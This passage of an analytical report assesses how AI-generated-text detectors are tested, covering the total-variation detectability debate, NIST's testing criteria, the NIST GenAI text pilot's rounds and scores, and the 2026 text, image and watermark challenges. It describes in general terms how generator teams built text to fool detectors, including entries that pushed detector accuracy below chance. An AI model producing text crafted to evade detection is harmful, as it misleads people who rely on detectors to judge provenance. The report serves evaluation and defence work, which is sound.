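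The formula is certain, but the pessimistic forecast holds only if TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues found this trend in a small artificial language and in four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. They made the GPT-2 calculation possible by sorting the vocabulary into five groups, which discards most of the detail a detector could use.

The 2026 results suggest that TV is still large. The gap between true and false positive rates can't exceed TV, so Pangram's perfect score in Epoch AI's test implies a TV close to 1 for 500-word passages from simple prompts. The results for imitated styles imply a TV of roughly 0.9 or more. A model trained to evade detection could come closer to human writing than the models tested.

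Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that detection is possible even with a small TV if the detector has many samples from one source. With a TV of 0.1, a detector's AUC on a single text is at most about 0.6. But small differences add up, so the TV between collections of texts approaches 1 exponentially as the collections grow. The number of samples needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV², so halving the TV quadruples the number.

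This works for a suspected bot account with thousands of posts, if the posts come from one source and the detector weighs them jointly. It is little help to a teacher with one essay. Flagging a person when any one of several texts looks synthetic is a different procedure, and it increases false positives, as the admissions data show. NIST left open how far the theory applies in practice.

### What a good test needs

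NIST's discussion of detection and its chapter on testing together set out what an informative test of a detector would require:

- The synthetic items should include output from generators that were absent from the detector's training data.
- Both the human-made and the synthetic items should resemble what people will submit in practice, in subject, language, accent and length, and with ordinary damage such as compression or background noise.
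- Some items should be partly synthetic, such as a photograph from which AI has removed one object. NIST describes these as a complication for every method and asks for research on locating the altered part.
- Testers should include adversarial changes, such as paraphrased text, deleted video frames and items designed to fool the detector. They need varied attacks, because a defence that works against one set may fail against another.
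- Where false accusations are costly, testers should report the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.01%.

Meeting the last requirement takes far more human-made material than most tests contain. If a detector flags none of 495 independent human texts, testers can say with 95% confidence only that its false positive rate is no higher than about 0.6%. To support a claimed rate of 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 human texts with no false positives. NIST acknowledged that building datasets that met its criteria was still difficult, even for narrow uses.

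NIST also says that whether an AUC of 0.95, or a true positive rate of 80% at a false positive rate of 1%, is good enough depends on the decisions that follow and what is at stake. A platform that sends flagged posts to human reviewers can tolerate errors that a university disciplinary panel can't. NIST has since taken up the evaluation of these techniques in a project to draft AI standards. The human rights organisation WITNESS, in its *Response to NIST's AI Standards “Zero Drafts” Pilot Project* (2025), urged NIST to evaluate detectors within their social setting as well as on technical performance.

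## What the NIST GenAI challenges test

NIST began its GenAI programme with a pilot study on text, which ran from April 2024 to January 2025. A pilot on images followed in 2025. NIST has announced four challenges for 2026, including the programme's first test of watermarks.

### How the text pilot worked

Each generator team received a set of topics and about 25 news articles on each. Its software had to write a summary of at most 250 words, without human help, for an analyst who needed it to make a decision. For comparison, NIST used summaries by four people on every topic. Detector teams saw the summaries but not the articles, and gave each summary a score between 0 (human) and 1 (AI).

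The teams competed in rounds. In the first, detectors scored summaries that NIST had made with two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The generator teams' first entries went into the second detector round, and their next entries into the third. Both sides could improve their systems between rounds. The last test set contained 1,503 AI summaries and 180 human-written ones. Submissions closed on 27 January 2025, a week after Trump revoked the order.

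Of the 172 entities that registered, only 6 entered generators and 11 entered detectors. Four teams did both, so there were 13 separate teams: eight from industry, four from academia and one from government. Iyer and colleagues identify the teams only by codes, so a university cannot use the results to choose a product. In *NIST GenAI (pilot) Text-to-Text Evaluation Results*, a presentation to the first GenAI workshop, Lee and Iyer (2025) wanted more developers of leading models to take part.

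### What the Brier score adds to AUC

AUC depends only on the order in which a detector ranks the texts. The Brier score also depends on the size of the scores. It is the mean squared gap between the detector's score, p, and the truth, which is 1 for an AI text and 0 for a human one. NIST calculates it separately for the two kinds of text:

BrierT = average of (1 − p)² over the AI texts

BrierN = average of p² over the human texts

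Brier score = λ × BrierT + (1 − λ) × BrierN

Here λ is the share of AI texts that a user expects to meet. Because that share is rarely known, NIST sets λ to one half. Without this weighting, a useless detector that gave every text a score of 1 would have looked good on the last test set, where 89% of the texts came from AI. Its Brier score would have been 0.11 unweighted, compared with 0.5 under equal weighting. Lee and Iyer found that one submission in the pilot had given every text a score of 1.

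A detector that always answers 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, so any detector with a higher score does worse than one that gives no information. This can happen even with a perfect AUC. Suppose a detector gives every AI text 0.99 and every human text 0.95. Its AUC is 1, because every AI text scores higher than every human one, but its BrierN is 0.90 and its overall Brier score is 0.45. A threshold of 0.97 would separate the texts without error, but a user who read the scores as probabilities would conclude that every human text was very likely written by AI.

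A milder version of this problem occurred in the pilot, where one first-round submission had an AUC of 0.968 on GPT-4 summaries but a BrierN of 0.234, about the same as if it had given every human summary a score of 0.48.

### What the detectors and generators achieved

The best submission in the first round, from an academic team, reached an AUC of 1.000 on GPT-4 summaries and 0.996 on GPT-3.5 summaries. The test included only 24 GPT-3.5 summaries and 40 human ones, so 0.996 means that the detector put about 4 of the 960 possible human-AI pairs in the wrong order. Another submission from the same team scored 0.48 on GPT-3.5, slightly worse than chance, because it gave almost every summary a score close to zero.

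GPT-4's summaries were no harder to detect than GPT-3.5's, although GPT-4 was the more advanced model. Iyer and colleagues list 12 submissions that were accurate and well calibrated on GPT-3.5, and all 12 had a higher AUC on GPT-4.

By the third round, one company's only submission had an AUC of about 0.997 against 26 of the roughly 50 generator entries, including GPT-4. This result is in the table of the best pairings, where the two columns of submission numbers appear to be swapped. As printed, the table shows 26 different detectors for the company, but the appendix lists one.

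Other detectors were much less consistent. The figures for one company's submission imply that it gave only scores of 0 or 1 and wrongly flagged one of the 180 human summaries. It detected every summary from seven entries by one generator team but none from two other entries by the same team. NIST described this weakness on unfamiliar generators in AI 100-4.

Some generator entries fooled most of the detectors. NIST recognises two ways to do this. A generator can write text so close to human writing that detectors do no better than chance, which gives an AUC near 0.5. Or it can write text that detectors score as more human than the human summaries, which gives an AUC below 0.5. In the most extreme case, an academic team's entry reduced one detector's AUC to 0.008. Reversing that detector's scores would identify the text almost perfectly, because the detector had relied on a real difference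 from human writing but scored it in the wrong direction.

Iyer and colleagues describe several measures of summary quality but report results only for detection. A generator could have gained an advantage by copying sentences from the articles, since people presumably wrote them and the detectors had no access to them. The published results do not distinguish such copying from good writing.

### Whether the detectors improved

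Iyer and colleagues conclude that detectors generally improved from round to round, based on the growing share of AUC values close to 1. Lee and Iyer give a simpler measure, the share of pairings between a detector submission and a generator entry that the detector won.

| Detector round | AI summaries | Human summaries | Outside detector teams | Detector submissions | Detector win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
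| 1 | 64 | 40 | 11 | 50 | 52% |
| 2 | 430 | 100 | 8 | 137 | 56% |
| 3 | 1,503 | 180 | 6 | 161, including one from NIST | 76% |

A detector won if its AUC was above 0.5 and its BrierT was below 0.25. This is a low standard, because an AUC of 0.51 was enough and BrierN did not count. The detector that gives human texts a score of 0.95 would therefore win every match.

Factors other than better detectors could also explain the rise from 52% to 76%. The test sets differed, and the third may have been easier. One company supplied at least four fifths of the new generator entries in that round, so a detector that recognised this company's style could win a large share of its matches. On the detector side, one company made 92 of the 161 submissions, compared with 8 of 50 in the first round, so its results dominate the later average.

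Teams also dropped out. If the weakest teams leave, the average rises even when nobody improves. But not every team that left was weak. The government team, which was gone by the third round, had reached an AUC of 0.987 on GPT-4 in the first.

Reusing the same texts may have helped the teams that stayed. Each test set contained the previous one, so 100 of the 180 human summaries in the last round had appeared before. NIST did not reveal which texts were human, but it returned results after each submission. A team that submitted dozens of versions could keep the settings that happened to suit those texts.

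Better evidence of improvement comes from the company that made only one submission in each round. Its AUC on GPT-4 summaries rose from 0.938 in the first round to 0.997 in the third, and its BrierN fell from 0.074 to 0.006. The generating model was the same, and the company could not pick the best of many attempts within a round. NIST's finding is therefore probably right for at least some teams, but the win rates do not measure how much they improved. To measure that, NIST would have to run each team's first and last detectors on the same new summaries.

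Lee and Iyer called their figures descriptive statistics and warned against automatically applying them to real use. They also said that NIST would have to remove submissions that were not "real" before drawing inferences.

### The pilot and the requirements of AI 100-4

The pilot met NIST's requirements for adversarial testing better than its requirements for realistic material and low error rates.

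| What AI 100-4 called for | What the pilot did |
|---|---|
| Generators that detectors have not met | Met: new entries from outside teams in rounds 2 and 3, though older ones stayed in the test |
| Adversarial changes | Largely met: generators tried to fool detectors, but NIST did not report which tactics worked |
| Realistic, varied material | Mostly unmet: only short summaries of news articles |
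| Partly synthetic items | Unmet: every text counted as wholly human or wholly AI |
| True positive rate at a very low false positive rate | Unmet: NIST used 10%, while its example in AI 100-4 was 0.01% |
| Tests of provenance methods | Unmet: no watermarks or signed metadata |

At a false positive rate of 10%, a detector may wrongly flag 18 of the 180 human summaries. NIST could not have used a rate of 0.01% instead, because one error among 180 texts is a rate of 0.56%. Even a detector that made no errors would show, with 95% confidence, only that its rate was below about 1.7%. Showing that the rate was below 0.01% would take roughly 30,000 human texts, about 170 times as many as the pilot had. The 180 summaries also cover only 45 topics, so they provide less independent evidence than summaries of 180 different topics would.

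Collecting more human summaries of the same articles would be expensive, but NIST could measure false positives more precisely by adding ordinary texts written before chatbots became common. However, if the AI texts were all news summaries, a detector might score well by recognising the subject or format.

### The 2025 image pilot

The 2025 pilot applied the same contest to images. Over several rounds, NIST gave generator teams written scene descriptions to turn into pictures. Detectors had to decide whether AI had made a given image. *2025 NIST GenAI (Pilot) Evaluation Plan for Image Generators* (Awad, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the synthetic images are completely AI-generated and excludes AI enhancements that leave the meaning unchanged, such as resizing or sharpening.

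The pilot therefore had the same gap as the text study, since a real photograph in which AI has replaced one person is not completely AI-generated. The programme's front page, where NIST announces the 2026 challenges, also has two publications. Both are about the text pilot, so they don't show how well the image detectors did.

### The 2026 text challenge

In its evaluation plan for the next text challenge, NIST (2026) added a third role, the prompter. For each topic, prompter teams write two sets of prompts for the generators, one meant to produce an accurate text and the other a misleading but believable one. NIST says it commissions the misleading texts to provide material for training detectors.

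Detectors must estimate how likely it is that AI wrote a text and predict how believable the public will find it. NIST plans to check the believability predictions against human judgements. This brings the test closer to the harm people worry about, since a machine-written text that nobody believes does little damage.

However, the plan defines believability both as the share of the public who would believe the main message and as the strength of one reader's belief, on a scale where 0.8 or more means "I strongly believe it". If every reader leaned only slightly towards belief, the score would be near 1 under the first definition and between 0.6 and 0.8 under the second.

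The plan also counts low believability scores for misleading texts as a success for the detector. That would reward a detector for wrongly predicting that people would disbelieve a convincing falsehood. NIST's *GenAI* page for the text challenge has a better criterion, which is how well the predictions match what people believe.

The new rules correct several faults of the pilot. Teams submit their software, and NIST runs it on its own servers against texts the teams never see. Teams must finish training beforehand, and NIST limits the number of submissions. These rules make it much harder to tune a detector to the test. NIST will also publish the teams' names with the results. It will add unmodified GPT, Claude and Gemini models for comparison, which partly makes up for the absence of leading developers.

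The plan still treats each text as either human or AI-generated, even though Iyer and colleagues recommended studying texts that people write with AI help. It relies on AUC and the Brier score and does not include the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. It also allows only models of US origin, for security and compliance reasons, and bans modified versions of any others. People who want to deceive can use Chinese open models, but the challenge will not test how well detectors handle text from those models.

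The challenge is behind its original schedule. NIST had planned to finish both scored phases by 30 October 2026, but the later schedule on the challenge's page lists the trial run for September and October and has no date for either scored phase.

### Watermarks, images and audio

The image-watermark challenge, which NIST scheduled to launch in October 2026, is the first in the programme to cover a provenance method. NIST says it will evaluate "Embedding and Detection capability" and that the evaluation plan "will be available soon". These tasks should show whether software can insert a mark in an image and find it again. It is unclear from this description whether NIST will also measure distortion, capacity, resistance to removal and forgery, or false positives on unmarked images. No announced challenge covers signed metadata such as C2PA's.

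The upcoming image and audio challenges will also test generators against detectors. The programme's scope includes video, but NIST has not announced a video challenge.

The programme's page now describes GenAI as a "super intelligence" testing programme. This is probably only a change in terminology. Trump signed an order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reports that the order applies to all executive departments and agencies.
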